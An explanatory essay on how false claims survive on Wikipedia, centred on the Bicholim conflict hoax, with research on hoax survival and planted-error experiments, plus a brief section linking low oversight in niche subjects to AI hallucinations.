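# Oversight in subjects that almost nobody checks, from Wikipedia hoaxes to AI claims

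## What has to happen for a false claim to be caught?

In July 2007 someone added to the English-language Wikipedia a long article on the Bicholim conflict, a fictitious undeclared war between colonial Portugal and India's Maratha Empire. The article stood for more than five years and was rated a "good article" for most of that time, according to *An article is a construct* (2013), an opinion piece in The Signpost, a newspaper about Wikipedia written by its volunteers. A volunteer grants the "good article" rating after a review.

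Anyone can edit Wikipedia. Volunteers write the articles, rate them and delete the bad ones, and the site keeps public records of their work. These records make it a good place to study oversight, meaning the people, rules and tools meant to find and correct false or harmful output. Oversight tends to be weakest in niche subjects, where few people know enough to judge a claim. Sue Gardner, who then ran the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged this in a newspaper article in January 2013. According to Kolbe's summary in *Hoaxes draw media attention; Sue Gardner's op-ed; Women of Wikipedia*, she said the article on Barack Obama was neutral and accurate because many people watched it closely, and that the weakest articles were those on obscure topics, where small mistakes can last for months or years.

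Most of the figures on Wikipedia's fabrications come from *Disinformation on the Web* (2016), in which Kumar, West and Leskovec studied 21,218 hoax articles. A hoax article is one that somebody deliberately wrote about something that does not exist or never happened. Kumar and colleagues distinguish these from hoax facts, which are false statements about real things, such as the claim that the American journalist John Seigenthaler was involved in the Kennedy assassinations. Editors can tag a whole article as a hoax, but they have no tag for one false sentence in a mostly correct article. The counts therefore include invented wars and people but leave out invented details in biographies of real people, which may well be more common.

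### The chain and its arithmetic

Before a false claim is removed, somebody has to read it, suspect it, be able to check it, take the trouble to check it, and act on the result. If any step fails, the claim stays up. Minh Nguyễn, a Wikipedia editor, described one such failure in a comment under The Signpost's piece. In 2008, an acquaintance told Nguyễn that a student had made up the article on Chen Fang, supposedly the mayor of a small Chinese town. Nguyễn proposed deleting it because news reports named a different mayor. The hoaxer removed the deletion notice and cited a paywalled source. Nguyễn promised to look it up once back on campus but never did, and the article stayed up until 2012.

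The chain can be written as a rate:

*r = n × p*, where *p = s × a × e × c*

Here *r* is the expected number of successful detections per day and *n* is the number of readers per day. The chance that any one reader completes the chain is *p*, and it has four parts:

- *s* is the share of readers who suspect the claim.
- *a* is the share of those suspicious readers who are able to check it.
- *e* is the share of those able readers who make the effort.
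- *c* is the share of those checkers who go on to correct or report what they found.

If readers act independently and nothing else changes, the claim takes an average of 1/*r* days to catch, and the chance that it is still up after *d* days is roughly *e*^(−*rd*). Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the effort term.

The numbers in the following table are invented to show how the formula behaves. In every row, one reader in 50 suspects the claim, one in 20 of the suspicious readers who can check it does so, and half of those who check it act. Only the traffic and the share of suspicious readers who can check it vary.

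| Page (invented numbers) | Readers per day | Able to check | Chance per reader (*p*) | Average wait | Still up after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 5,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 4 days | practically never |
| Obscure, same kind of reader | 5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 | 11 years | 63% |
| Obscure, hardly any reader able to check | 5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200,000 | 110 years | 96% |
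| Obscure, mostly specialist readers | 5 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4,000 | 2.2 years | 10% |

Lower traffic alone lengthens the wait from days to a decade. But an obscure page may have knowledgeable readers. If the few people who look up a minor colonial war are mostly historians of the region, their knowledge makes up for part of the missing traffic, though in this example not nearly all of it.

Five readers a day is a realistic figure. Kolbe puts the Bicholim article at 150 to 250 views a month in 2012, or five to eight a day. Such low readership seems to be normal on Wikipedia. Kumar and colleagues found a median of 3 views a day for hoaxes that lasted at least a week, and 3.5 for genuine articles created on the same days.

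The first two rows assume that *p* is the same for every article. Kumar and colleagues reasoned that if it were, hoaxes should be caught after roughly the same total number of views, whether those views came quickly or slowly. They found instead that long-lived hoaxes had collected more views in total. This doesn't settle the question, because a hoax that escapes by luck keeps collecting views, which would produce some of the same pattern even with a constant *p*. Their other result is stronger evidence that *p* varies. Hoaxes with more daily traffic were caught sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so a good deal must depend on the particular hoax and on who happens to read it.

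Wikipedia readers rarely make the effort to open a reference. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi and colleagues (2020) logged every click from English Wikipedia articles to their references over one month. About one page view in 300 led to a click (0.29% overall, 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on phones). *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on how people read Wikipedia, restates the result as a little over 14 million clicks in a month on more than 35 million reference links, an average of one click per link every two and a half months. At the overall rate, an article with five views a day would get one click on any of its references about every ten weeks.

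Even when readers click these links, they are mostly not checking the article's claims. People clicked more on short pages and on low-quality pages, which suggested to Piccardi and colleagues that readers go to the references when the article lacks what they came for. A reader looking for more information may still notice a discrepancy, but they can't click through to a printed book cited without a link.

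### What counts as a check

People use "check" for activities that catch quite different errors. An existence check tests whether a cited source is real, for example by seeing whether a library catalogue lists the book or whether the journal published an article with that title. This doesn't require reading the source. A support check tests whether the source says what the article cites it for, so somebody has to obtain the source, read the relevant part and understand it.

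The Signpost's piece sorts false content by what it would take to expose it. If a false statement has no reference, editors often remove or tag it quickly because the gap is visible on the page. If it cites a source that does not exist, an existence check can expose it. If it cites a real source that does not support it, an existence check is falsely reassuring, because the book is in the catalogue and the footnote looks fine. Only a support check, which compares the claim with the source, helps in that case. The source itself may be wrong, but a support check at least ties the claim to something outside the article.

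Most readers go by whether the text looks right. Kumar and colleagues tested how well that works by showing people pairs of articles, one hoax and one genuine, and asking which was the hoax. The 64 hoaxes had each lasted at least a month with a reasonable readership, and the 64 genuine articles closely matched them in length, links and formatting. Participants, recruited online, could read both texts but could not search the web. Across 3,200 judgements they picked the hoax 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

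Participants tended to suspect the shorter article and the one with fewer links to other Wikipedia pages, although in these pairs the hoax was more often the longer one. Only 31% of judgements were right for the article on DXMM, a real radio station in the Philippines, which was very short, clumsily phrased and without links. Participants misjudged an article on an invented Malaysian television channel about as often. The researchers had matched the articles on appearance, so the test was harder than ordinary reading, where a bad hoax is often easy to spot. The test still fairly represents the hoaxes that matter, because a hoaxer who wants an article to last will format it properly.

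### Wikipedia's layers of review

A false article on Wikipedia first has to get past patrol, an experienced editor's initial check of a new article. Wikipedia introduced patrol in November 2007, four months after the Bicholim article appeared. Kumar and colleagues found that patrollers reached 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. According to Wikipedia's new pages patrol page, as it stood in 2024, a patroller looks at any automatic warnings and at the page's history, reads the article, and reviews "or at least spot check[s]" the listed sources "where accessible". The last condition exempts offline and paywalled sources, the kind a careful hoaxer would cite. Articles by authors with a trusted status skip patrol. The standard is also deliberately low, since a page passes unless it is entirely unsuitable for the encyclopedia.

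After patrol, an article depends largely on watchlists, which show editors each later change to the pages they choose to follow. This works well against vandalism, which appears as a sudden odd edit, but a watcher sees no such edit when an article was false from its first version. No rule requires anyone to watch a given page, or requires watchers to read its sources. The Signpost's piece quotes an editor, Cla68, who had become more or less the only person fixing articles in one subject area and did not have time for them all.

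Good article review is more thorough, but it happens only if somebody nominates the article. One volunteer judges whether the article meets Wikipedia's criteria, which require it to be well written, verifiable, broad in coverage, neutral, stable and, if possible, illustrated. A verifiable article must cite reliable sources in the text and contain no original research. A reviewer can see that the footnotes are there without opening any of them, and in 2013 reviewers apparently did no more than that in most cases. According to the Signpost's piece, they were not obliged to vet the sources and rarely did.

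The advice is now stricter. Under Wikipedia's good article reviewing guide (2026 copy), a reviewer should check about a tenth of the sources, and at least five, against the article. This is a support check on a sample. It should catch an article that is false throughout, since almost any footnote would reveal the problem. If only one footnote in fifty is bad, five checks have a one in ten chance of finding it. The reviewer doesn't need to know the subject. If most of the sources are out of reach, the reviewer is supposed to ask the nominator for access or for the relevant excerpt, but the nominator of a hoax is the hoaxer.

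To earn Wikipedia's highest rating, "featured article", an article goes through a review in which several editors may take part. Reviewers assess the sources, but they can do much of this from the footnotes alone. Wikipedia's guidance on source reviewing for featured article candidates treats the publisher as the key factor in reliability, and a reviewer can read the publisher's name in a footnote even if that publisher never issued the book cited. Reviewers decide for themselves whether to check that the sources support the article's claims. In a short essay on Wikipedia, one source reviewer reports usually doing so only for people nominating their first or second article, and otherwise trusting the nominator.

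Trust of this kind saves a lot of work and is mostly deserved. It failed badly with the editor Legolas2186, who according to Kolbe wrote close to 100 "good" articles and several "featured" ones. Another editor checked the sourcing and found that Legolas2186 had habitually falsified or invented quotations and sources. The article on Madonna, featured since 2010, lost its featured rating in 2012.

The last layer is the deletion discussion, in which editors argue for about a week over whether to delete an article. Before opening one, an editor is supposed to look for outside sources in several kinds of search engine, according to Wikipedia's new pages patrol page. Administrators can delete blatant hoaxes at once, without discussion. Kumar and colleagues found that 88% of the hoaxes that editors eventually deleted were gone within a day of the first flag. In 960 cases, editors cleared an article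 that somebody had wrongly flagged. The hard part comes earlier, because the process cannot start until someone becomes suspicious, which can take years.

### Why the question arises for AI

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from a huge body of text how to produce more text. It will answer a question about an eighteenth-century skirmish in Goa as readily as one about the Second World War. But few people can judge the answer about Goa, and their number doesn't grow as the model writes more answers.

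Some of those answers will contain hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that an AI model produces. Unlike a hoax, a hallucination does not require anyone to intend it, but the reader still has to compare the claim with the ground truth. Ground truth is the correct answer, whether or not anyone has established it. Anyone with a calculator can get the ground truth for a sum. If the claim is about a village's tax records in a colonial archive, perhaps a dozen people could find and read them. Nobody yet has the ground truth for an open research question, and neither an existence check nor a support check will supply it.

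The terms of the formula also change. A Wikipedia article stays in one place and keeps gaining readers, so an error in it has many chances to be caught even if *p* is tiny. An answer in a private chat usually has one reader, who often asked because they did not know. If nobody else reads it, and *p* is the invented one in 20,000, the chance that anyone ever catches the error is also one in 20,000.

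The effort of writing a convincing hoax used to provide some protection too. According to the Signpost's piece, elaborate hoaxes are rare because the hoaxer has to understand citations, make up convincing sources and write in the right style, and most vandals won't bother. A language model can produce fluent, well-formatted text with references on any subject in seconds, even for someone who doesn't mean to deceive anybody.

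## How did an invented war pass review and last five years?

Whoever invented the Bicholim conflict put a lot of work into it. The article ran to about 4,500 words, and Wikipedia keeps a copy for study under the title *List of hoaxes on Wikipedia/Bicholim conflict*. It starts with real history, describing the Portuguese colony of Goa on India's west coast and the Inquisition that persecuted heretics there. In the invented war, an informant wrongly tells the Marathas, the colony's inland neighbours, in 1640 that Portuguese troops are massing at a small town called Ibrampur. Maratha cavalry cross the border, and months of skirmishing follow. The two sides fight over a village called Vathadeo, its inhabitants riot, and the besieged Marathas give up in January 1641 when their food runs out. A treaty confirms the prewar border.

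The hoaxer also explained why readers would find nothing about the war elsewhere. According to the article, nobody calls it a war because neither side declared one, and film-makers and novelists ignored it because the fighting was short and did little damage. Also according to the article, Portuguese and Marathi histories omit the casualties of the worst battle, and a Goan historian named David D'Souza suggests that both sides were afraid to admit their losses.

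A reader could have noticed some of the article's faults without opening a book. The Portuguese attack Ibrampur in August 1640, wait out a stalemate of about a week, and then get permission to use artillery in "early July". The hoaxer says the Maratha Empire would eventually come out of the conquests of its founder, Shivaji, but in the next sentence gives it a border with Goa in 1635. The closing section credits the treaty with keeping the Marathas out of Goa for good, and so with Portugal's hold on the colony until 1961. If a treaty had settled Goa's fate for three centuries, historians would have written a lot about it. Honest articles also contain muddled dates and inflated claims, so these faults don't prove a hoax.

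### The footnotes

Almost every sentence about the fighting ends in a footnote. The copy in Wikipedia's list of hoaxes has 151 citations, distributed as follows. "Valid" in the last column means only that the number's final digit, which is calculated from the others, is correct.

| Work, as the hoaxer listed it | Citations | Mainly used for | ISBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan Vasantakulan, *Bharatiya Struggles* (1998) | 101 | The fighting | Valid |
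| Mark Thompson, *Mistrust between states* (1996) | 27 | Causes, treaty, legacy | Valid |
| David D'Souza, *Roots of conflict in Portuguese Goa* (1961) | 14 | Disputed points, reprisals | Invalid |
| William Harris Rule, *History of the Inquisition* (1868) | 6 | Background on Goa | Valid |
| Three other notes | 3 | Background, one uprising, one place | One valid, two without a number |

The first three works account for 94% of the citations. The hoaxer made two of their writers disagree, which looks like the balance between scholars that Wikipedia editors are asked to provide. D'Souza holds that local Hindus thought their governor was biased against them and were ready to side with the Marathas, while Srinivasan thinks the Hindus stayed loyal.

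The news reports overstated how much of the bibliography was false. Morris broke the story in the online newspaper The Daily Dot with *After a half-decade, massive Wikipedia hoax finally exposed*, which reported that none of the books appeared to exist. The news agency UPI repeated this, and AFP's *Wikipedia's 'Goan war' unmasked as elaborate hoax* (2013) also described the cited sources as non-existent. But the bibliography included William Hunter's *Imperial Gazetteer of India*, a real reference work of the 1880s, which the hoaxer cited for arrests by the Inquisition. Kolbe wrote, more accurately, that the Wikipedia article's key sources were made up. A sceptic who looked up Hunter first would have found the book and might have stopped checking.

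### Two reviews in 2007

The Signpost dates the article to 4 July 2007. According to Kolbe, an account called "A-b-a-a-a-a-a-a-b-a" created it. Morris was more cautious, because administrators had deleted the page's edit history along with the article. He called the account a likely suspect that members of a forum about Wikipedia had identified, and reported that it had written a large part of the text. Nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

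Patrol did not exist yet, so the first formal check was the good article review. Kolbe places the approval in October 2007, while Morris puts it about two months after the article's creation, which would be a few weeks earlier. The archived review shows that a volunteer worked carefully, listing dozens of corrections to the wording. On accuracy, he asked for a missing reference and the books' ISBNs. He passed the article within a week.

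The review probably made the hoax harder to detect. The corrections smoothed the prose, and the ISBNs made the bibliography look complete. The experiment with paired articles showed that readers use appearance as evidence, so a reviewer who improves the appearance of a false article unintentionally helps the hoaxer. This reviewer had no reason to think he was doing so, because most nominated articles are honest attempts and their authors benefit from such corrections.

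He probably didn't know the subject either. The Signpost's piece describes good article reviewers as veterans of the process and experienced editors who want to try something new and help with a permanent backlog. They mostly review unfamiliar topics. Such a reviewer can judge the prose immediately but has to do research to judge the history.

In October 2007, the same account nominated the article for the higher rating of "featured article", which only 3,772 of more than four million English articles held at the time of Morris's report. The nominator admitted that the conflict "doesn't have more than a few chapters in literature based on it", which lowered expectations much as the article's own excuses did.

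The bid failed. According to Morris, the reviewers objected that the article relied too much on a few weak sources. This was a fair complaint, since two thirds of the citations went to one book, but they took it as a fault in the author's research and didn't ask whether the books existed. They withheld a high rating, but if they had found that the sources didn't exist, they would have had a reason to delete the article.

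After this rejection, the article kept its lower "good article" rating. Editors who thought the sourcing too thin for a featured article had no duty to reopen the good article review, and apparently nobody did. Kolbe reports that the author's account stopped editing, so doubtful readers had nobody to ask for a scan of a cited page.

### Readers who noticed something

In August 2011 a reader pointed out on the article's talk page, where editors discuss its contents, that Shivaji would have been a child in 1640. The objection was serious because the article said Shivaji was the Maratha leader and had negotiated the peace treaty in person with the Portuguese governor. But the reader proposed a later date for the war and did not doubt that it had happened.

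This reader got further than almost anyone else. They knew enough to see a contradiction and reported it, but they misdiagnosed the problem. A wrong date is the most likely explanation for an impossible age in an otherwise trustworthy article, and this one had dozens of footnotes and a quality rating. Changing the war's date would have taken more than a small edit, because the hoaxer had tied the outbreak to the end of a Dutch blockade and to a Maratha treaty with Mysore, both in 1639. Anyone who looked for the right date in the cited books would have discovered that the books didn't exist. The article stayed up for another 16 months.

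At some point an editor also noticed that the most heavily cited book, *Bharatiya Struggles*, was cited without page numbers. Its entry in Wikipedia's list of hoaxes carries the tag "page needed", which flags the problem but leaves later editors to fix it. The tag covered 101 citations, and nobody could have supplied the missing pages. Another tag marks the odd phrase "line of offence" as needing clarification.

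Hoaxes on Wikipedia normally receive small improvements of this kind. The Signpost quotes a description of another hoax, the Quazer Beast, which editors had categorised, copy-edited and linked to, and which somebody had even vandalised. People can do all of this without deciding whether the subject is real, but the result is a page that many people seem to have looked over.

### How many people saw it?

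Kolbe gives 150 to 250 views a month for 2012, and John Vandenberg, commenting on the same piece, put the figure at 120 or more a month since January 2008. Over the roughly 66 months the article stood, 120 views a month makes about 8,000 views, and 250 makes about 16,500. The total is probably in the lower half of that range, because 250 is the top of the estimate for a single year. Views also include repeat visits and visits by editors making routine changes, so the number of people who read the article through must be smaller.

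The formula for catching a false claim helps show how surprising the article's survival was. If one view in 20,000 led to a detection, the made-up rate used earlier, the article would have had a 44% to 67% chance of lasting through the views it received in five years, so its survival would be unremarkable. If one view in 1,000 led to a detection, its chance of lasting through even 8,000 views would have been less than 1 in 2,000.

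The Bicholim conflict's long survival is weaker evidence than it seems that the real rate was far below one in 1,000, because the hoax is well known for having lasted. Kumar and colleagues mention it among the extreme cases that the press likes to cover, and among as many hoaxes as they studied, a few will survive by very rare luck. The case is good evidence of how review can fail, but not of how often it does.

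### The discovery

An editor called ShelfSkewed found the hoax in December 2012. Kolbe, writing about a month later for Wikipedia's own newspaper, reported that ShelfSkewed was working through a maintenance category of articles with invalid ISBNs. Morris wrote that ShelfSkewed looked into the sources "for no apparent reason", and UPI, summarising The Daily Dot's report, presented this as an arbitrary decision. Kolbe's explanation is the better one, because Morris's phrase shows only that he knew of no reason, and UPI added no independent evidence.

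The ISBN explanation also fits the surviving text. Of the five ISBNs in the bibliography, only the one for D'Souza's supposed 1961 book fails the check-digit test. The ISBNs for the two invented books that supported most of the article pass it. So the article was probably in the category because of one wrong digit in the ISBN of a source that accounted for 14 of 151 citations. If that ISBN had ended in 5 instead of 2, ShelfSkewed might never have opened the page.

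The reviewer's request in 2007 probably led to that digit. He asked for ISBNs, the hoaxer had to produce some for books that did not exist, and one of them was invalid. No source traces the whole sequence, so this is an inference. If it is right, the good article review accidentally contributed to the discovery five years later. The reviewer had obtained evidence that could expose the hoax, but he treated it as a formatting detail.

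A wrong ISBN is usually a typing mistake, and an editor would ordinarily look up the book to correct it. ShelfSkewed was presumably making this kind of routine correction when searching for Thompson's *Mistrust between states*, which the hoaxer had attributed to Oxford University Press. According to the deletion request that Morris quotes, the book had no record in WorldCat, a combined catalogue of libraries around the world. The publisher's website did not mention it, and Alibris and ABE, two sites for used books, had no copies. Web searches for the conflict and for many of the sources found only text that came from the article.

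These are existence checks, which ShelfSkewed could do without reading Portuguese or knowing anything about Goa. Choosing Thompson made the result particularly convincing, because a book published by a major academic press in 1996 should have left some trace in libraries or shops. Failing to find a privately printed pamphlet from 1961 would have been much weaker evidence.

For five and a half years, nobody openly questioned whether the war took place. Then, on 29 December 2012, ShelfSkewed proposed deleting the article, calling it "a clever and elaborate hoax, but a hoax nonetheless". Six other editors agreed. Kolbe reports that the article was deleted the same day, though accounts differ by a day. The Signpost's piece gives 28 January 2013, which must be a mistake, because The Daily Dot reported the deletion on New Year's Day.

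### Would a basic search have been enough in 2007?

In a comment under The Signpost's piece, an editor called Gatoclass granted that the prose might be well crafted but called the hoax "transparent and easily detectable". Gatoclass thought it would almost certainly have been exposed immediately by the basic checks for "Did you know", a feature on Wikipedia's main page that presents facts from new articles. The editor proposed treating an article as suspicious when none of its major references can be verified online and nothing elsewhere corroborates its contents.

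This was harder than it sounds in hindsight. "Did you know" has let hoaxes through as well. The Signpost's list of notable hoaxes includes the Baldock Beer Disaster, which appeared in that feature in November 2005 and survived until June 2007. A hoax on the German Wikipedia reached the equivalent feature in 2013 and spent two hours on the main page before somebody caught it. The rule would also make many genuine articles look suspicious, because sources on small wars, minor officials and vanished villages are often out of print and not online. Reviewers who see many such articles learn to treat the lack of online sources as normal.

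Gatoclass is still right about this article. Library catalogues and booksellers' sites were online in 2007, and looking up three titles would have taken a few minutes. The obscurity of the subject could not explain the missing Oxford book. UPI quotes William Beutler, a consultant on Wikipedia, as saying that craftier hoaxes are harder to catch. This hoax was crafty in its writing and its imitation of scholarship, but anyone could have exposed it by searching a catalogue for the titles it cited.

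Nobody had the job of making the decisive check. Almost any reader with an internet connection could have made it, so a shortage of experts can't explain why the hoax lasted five years. Good article reviewers were not obliged to vet sources, the featured article reviewers could reject the article without doing so, and ordinary readers reasonably assumed that an article with a quality rating had already had its sources checked. The Signpost describes taking citations at face value as standard practice among Wikipedia's editors, who come to write and find checking other people's references tedious. ResMar, a commenter on Kolbe's report, said the reason was that checking sources is "boring".

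The subject's obscurity also helped the hoax indirectly, because readers were able to check it but nothing prompted them to. If the hoaxer had invented a war between France and Spain, many readers would have known enough to wonder why they had never heard of it, and one of them would probably have searched for it. But most readers expected not to have heard of a border conflict in seventeenth-century Goa. A faulty number eventually prompted ShelfSkewed to check, and noticing it required no familiarity with Indian history.

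After the hoax, editors discussed the problem and revised the guidance for good article reviewers, according to a note to The Signpost's piece. But a hoaxer who cited real books would have been harder to catch, because ShelfSkewed's searches would have found nothing wrong with the citations.

### Copies

After the article was deleted from Wikipedia, Kolbe found copies of it on dozens of other websites. Morris named two of them, New World Encyclopedia and Encyclo. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its text, and the owners of these sites do not have to update their copies when an editor corrects the original.

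Some of the copies were on paper, because companies print Wikipedia articles as books. Morris found one containing the Bicholim conflict on sale for $20. The Russian bookseller Books.ru listed another, advertising "High Quality Content by WIKIPEDIA articles!" above the hoaxer's opening paragraph. That book has a valid ISBN. The hoax had come to light when ShelfSkewed checked a faulty ISBN and found that the book did not exist, but the same check on this title would lead to a real book.

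### A trusted editor and a famous subject

This kind of failure can also happen in articles on famous subjects. Legolas2186, the editor who falsified sources in highly rated articles, wrote largely about Madonna. Kolbe reports that other editors warned him several times in 2009 about adding unsourced information. The Madonna article still won its featured rating a year later, and lost it only after the editor Binksternet began investigating Legolas2186's sourcing.

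Madonna's article had plenty of readers who knew the subject well. But Legolas2186 put made-up quotations and sources into articles about real people and real records, where a fan would find most of the surrounding text correct. Knowing Madonna's career well doesn't help much with deciding whether a particular magazine printed a particular sentence, because somebody has to find the magazine to check. According to the Signpost's piece, even the most demanding review of featured articles can miss a falsification as innocent-looking as a new quotation.

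Legolas2186's record also protected him. The Bicholim account had only one article, while he had close to a hundred rated good, and each rating made the next nomination look safer. But if reviewers were not opening the sources, each approval repeated the same incomplete check. The 2009 warnings were better evidence because they concerned his use of sources. He may also have wrongly concluded from them that every statement needed a footnote, though nobody has shown that this is why he began inventing footnotes.

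According to The Signpost, other editors spent months cleaning up because every article he had worked on was in doubt. Administrators blocked him indefinitely only after the Bicholim story drew attention to hoaxes. By then he had not edited for almost a year.

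## How long do hoaxes survive, and why do some last?

The Bicholim hoax lasted far longer than most. Kumar and colleagues measured how long their 21,218 hoax articles survived, from when a patroller first looked at the article until somebody flagged it as a hoax. Editors flagged 90% within an hour of patrol, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year.

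These figures are the best evidence for the view that Wikipedia handles hoaxes well. Volunteers remove the typical hoax almost immediately, usually before many people have seen it. Even among hoaxes that lasted a week, 86% had fewer than ten views a day. Kumar and colleagues concluded that most hoaxes have negligible impact.

The measured survival time leaves out the wait for patrol, which is normally less than a day but can be much longer. In spring 2015, 5,476 pages were waiting for review, and the oldest had waited about 111 days, according to IOL's *Hoax lasts 9 years 9 months 3 days*, a reprint of a Washington Post article.

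About 1,700 hoaxes survived their first day, and after that they were removed much more slowly. They had a 90% chance of lasting at least one more day, a 50% chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year, so about 300 lasted more than a year.

### Why older hoaxes look safer

Kumar and colleagues also found that the longer a hoax had survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving. Hoaxes may become safer with age, for example because readers trust a page that has been up for years, but the same pattern would appear even if none did.

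Suppose hoaxers create 1,000 articles on the same day. Of these, 900 are on closely watched pages, where editors catch half of the remaining hoaxes each day. The other 100 are on barely watched pages, where editors catch one in 500 each day. In terms of the detection formula, *r* differs between the two groups but never changes for any one hoax. The share of all the hoaxes still standing after *t* days is

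*S*(*t*) = 0.9 × 0.5^*t* + 0.1 × 0.998^*t*

and a hoax that has already lasted *t* days has a chance of *S*(*t* + 365) / *S*(*t*) of lasting another year.

| Age of the hoaxes (invented numbers) | Left on closely watched pages | Left on barely watched pages | Chance that a survivor lasts another year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 900 | 100 | 5% |
| One day | 450 | 100 | 9% |
| One week | 7 | 99 | 45% |
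| One month | 0 | 94 | 48% |

A hoax on a barely watched page has a 48% chance of lasting another year, whether it was created today or a month ago. The average chance for all surviving hoaxes rises over time because editors remove the ones on closely watched pages first. After a week, almost all the survivors are on barely watched pages. If all pages fell into just these two groups, the average would stop rising at 48%, but real pages vary much more, so it can keep rising for years.

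This sorting can't be the whole explanation, because an individual hoax's chance of detection also falls after patrol. A patroller who has passed an article normally has no reason to come back to it. The published figures don't separate this drop from the sorting, so they don't show whether a five-year-old hoax is less likely to be caught than it was at one year.

The example also helps explain how editors can catch most hoaxes quickly while most of the hoaxes on the site at any moment are old. If hoaxers created the same batch of 1,000 every day, 900 would go on closely watched pages and last two days on average, and 100 would go on barely watched pages and last 500 days. At any time, about 1,800 hoaxes would be standing on closely watched pages and 50,000 on barely watched ones. The barely watched pages would get a tenth of the new hoaxes but hold 97% of the hoaxes a reader could come across.

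### The hoaxes nobody has found

Kumar and colleagues could count only hoaxes that an editor had flagged and deleted. This is the main limit of their survival figures, because the longest-lived hoaxes are the most likely to be missing. Nobody knows how many hoaxes more than a year old were still undetected when they did their count. If there were 300, the share lasting over a year would double to nearly 3%. With 3,000, it would be about 14%.

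Researchers trained a program to recognise hoaxes, ran it over Wikipedia's history and found some that editors had missed. An article about "Steve Moertel", supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, had stood for 6 years and 11 months. Another, about "Maurice Foxell", supposedly a children's author with a knighthood, had lasted 1 year and 7 months. Editors deleted both articles.

The study's dates also make survival times look shorter. It covers only articles that went through patrol, and the long-lived hoaxes the researchers examined in detail date from a period of a little over seven years. A hoax created near the end of that period could be counted only if somebody caught it quickly.

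The count may also include articles that weren't hoaxes, because the researchers accepted the editors' verdicts. If editors mistook an article on a real but very obscure person for a hoax and deleted it, the researchers would have counted it as one.

### Planted falsehoods

Experimenters who plant their own false statements avoid the problem of undiscovered hoaxes, because they know how many there are to find. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes an early test in which Alexander Halavais, a professor, added errors to Wikipedia. They included claims that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years and that the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* had won an Oscar for film editing. Halavais expected such obscure errors to last for some time, but volunteers removed all of them within three hours.

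The philosopher P. D. Magnus got a less flattering result when he tested how often editors quickly correct small inaccurate changes (Magnus 2008, *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*). In November and December 2007, he added short "fibs" to articles about philosophers and followed each for 48 hours. His *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists 36 of them. Editors removed 15 within the 48 hours, marked three as needing a citation and left 18 alone.

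Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, reported a median response time of 2 hours and 15 minutes. Half of the fibs got no response within 48 hours, so this median can only describe the ones that did. A survival study based on discovered hoaxes similarly leaves out the ones nobody has found.

The comments in Magnus's list also show that editors often removed a fib without establishing that it was false. The editor who deleted a claim about Michel Foucault's paintings sent a standard warning about adding material without a source. Another editor cited "undue weight to trivial assertion" when removing a supposed nickname for Martin Heidegger. One vandalism patroller removed the fibs about Carl Hempel, Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas in the order Magnus had entered them, and a different editor removed another three in a row. Both had probably looked up the same user's other additions, which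 Wikipedia lists publicly. Magnus had tried to make such tracing difficult, according to Anderson. Counting each run as a single discovery lowers the share of fibs that editors removed from 42% to about a third.

Some of the fibs that lasted were in articles about famous philosophers. Nobody touched the claims that Descartes had briefly been a Freemason, that friends had passed around manuscripts of Kant's poetry, or that Nietzsche had considered burning unsold copies of a book for the insurance money. A fib about David Hume wrestling with local sportsmen was still up after almost 52 hours, when a vandal filled part of the article with sexual nonsense. The editor who cleaned up the vandalism noticed the wrestling claim and asked for a citation two minutes later. As with the faulty ISBN in the Bicholim article, a careful reader found the fib because of an unrelated fault.

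Magnus (2023) repeated the experiment in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, and calls the original methods crude and the new results "surprisingly similar". In a blog post, *It took me years to write it* (2023), he says that the worry about Wikipedia mostly faded without anyone resolving it. He also passes on Jim Hendler's objection that Wikipedia had changed its culture and practices to meet some of the criticism. Magnus and Hendler can both be right, since stricter rules for new articles may have stopped many whole hoaxes while doing little about one invented sentence in an old article.

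Gregory Kohs, a former editor and a critic of Wikipedia, ran a longer test in 2015. IOL reports that he put outlandish errors into 31 articles and that half were still there after more than two months. Kohs gives slightly different figures in his own summary, quoted in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist* (Durusau, 2015). He says that 63% of the errors in 30 articles lasted for weeks or months. One error claimed that inflammation hurts because the body releases rhyolite, a volcanic rock. Kohs estimated that more than 100,000 people saw it.

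Kohs started removing his errors, but an administrator blocked his account after he had fixed eight articles. Another editor then put the falsehoods back, reasoning that a blocked editor's changes should be undone on sight.

Kohs chose the articles and had a case to make, so his percentages can't be applied to Wikipedia as a whole. But the rhyolite claim is hard to dismiss, because the page was popular and many of its readers must have known enough to reject it. Presumably they thought it was a slip or left it for somebody else to fix. The Washington Post's writer noticed that an editor fixed an error about an obscure canal in New York, while errors about Ecuadorian customs, Indian legends and Japanese history stayed up. She linked this to Wikipedia's editors being mostly young, white, Western men. Her explanation is plausible, but four examples are too few to establish it.

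Ira Matetsky, a Wikipedia administrator, defended the site in the same article. He said that newspapers, books and satellite navigation make minor errors every day, and that the fair question is whether Wikipedia is more reliable than whatever else comes up first in a Google search. This is a good answer for most subjects, but the article notes that an invented subject may have no other results to compare.

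The experiments tested false details added to existing articles, and the survival figures track entire hoax articles. Half of Magnus's fibs drew no response in 48 hours, while only 8% of hoax articles survived more than a day after patrol. Patrollers check new articles but not new sentences in old ones, so Wikipedia's good record on hoax articles may not hold for false details.

### What successful hoaxes look like

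To find out why some hoaxes last, Kumar and colleagues selected 301 "successful" ones, which had passed patrol, stood for at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. They compared these with hoaxes that editors caught at patrol, ordinary real articles, and real articles that somebody had wrongly flagged as hoaxes. All the groups contained articles from the same days. "Plain text" in the table is the share of an article's source that is ordinary words rather than code for links, footnotes, images and fact boxes.

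| | Ordinary real articles | Real articles wrongly flagged | Successful hoaxes | Hoaxes caught at patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words (median) | 71 | 81 | 134 | 105 |
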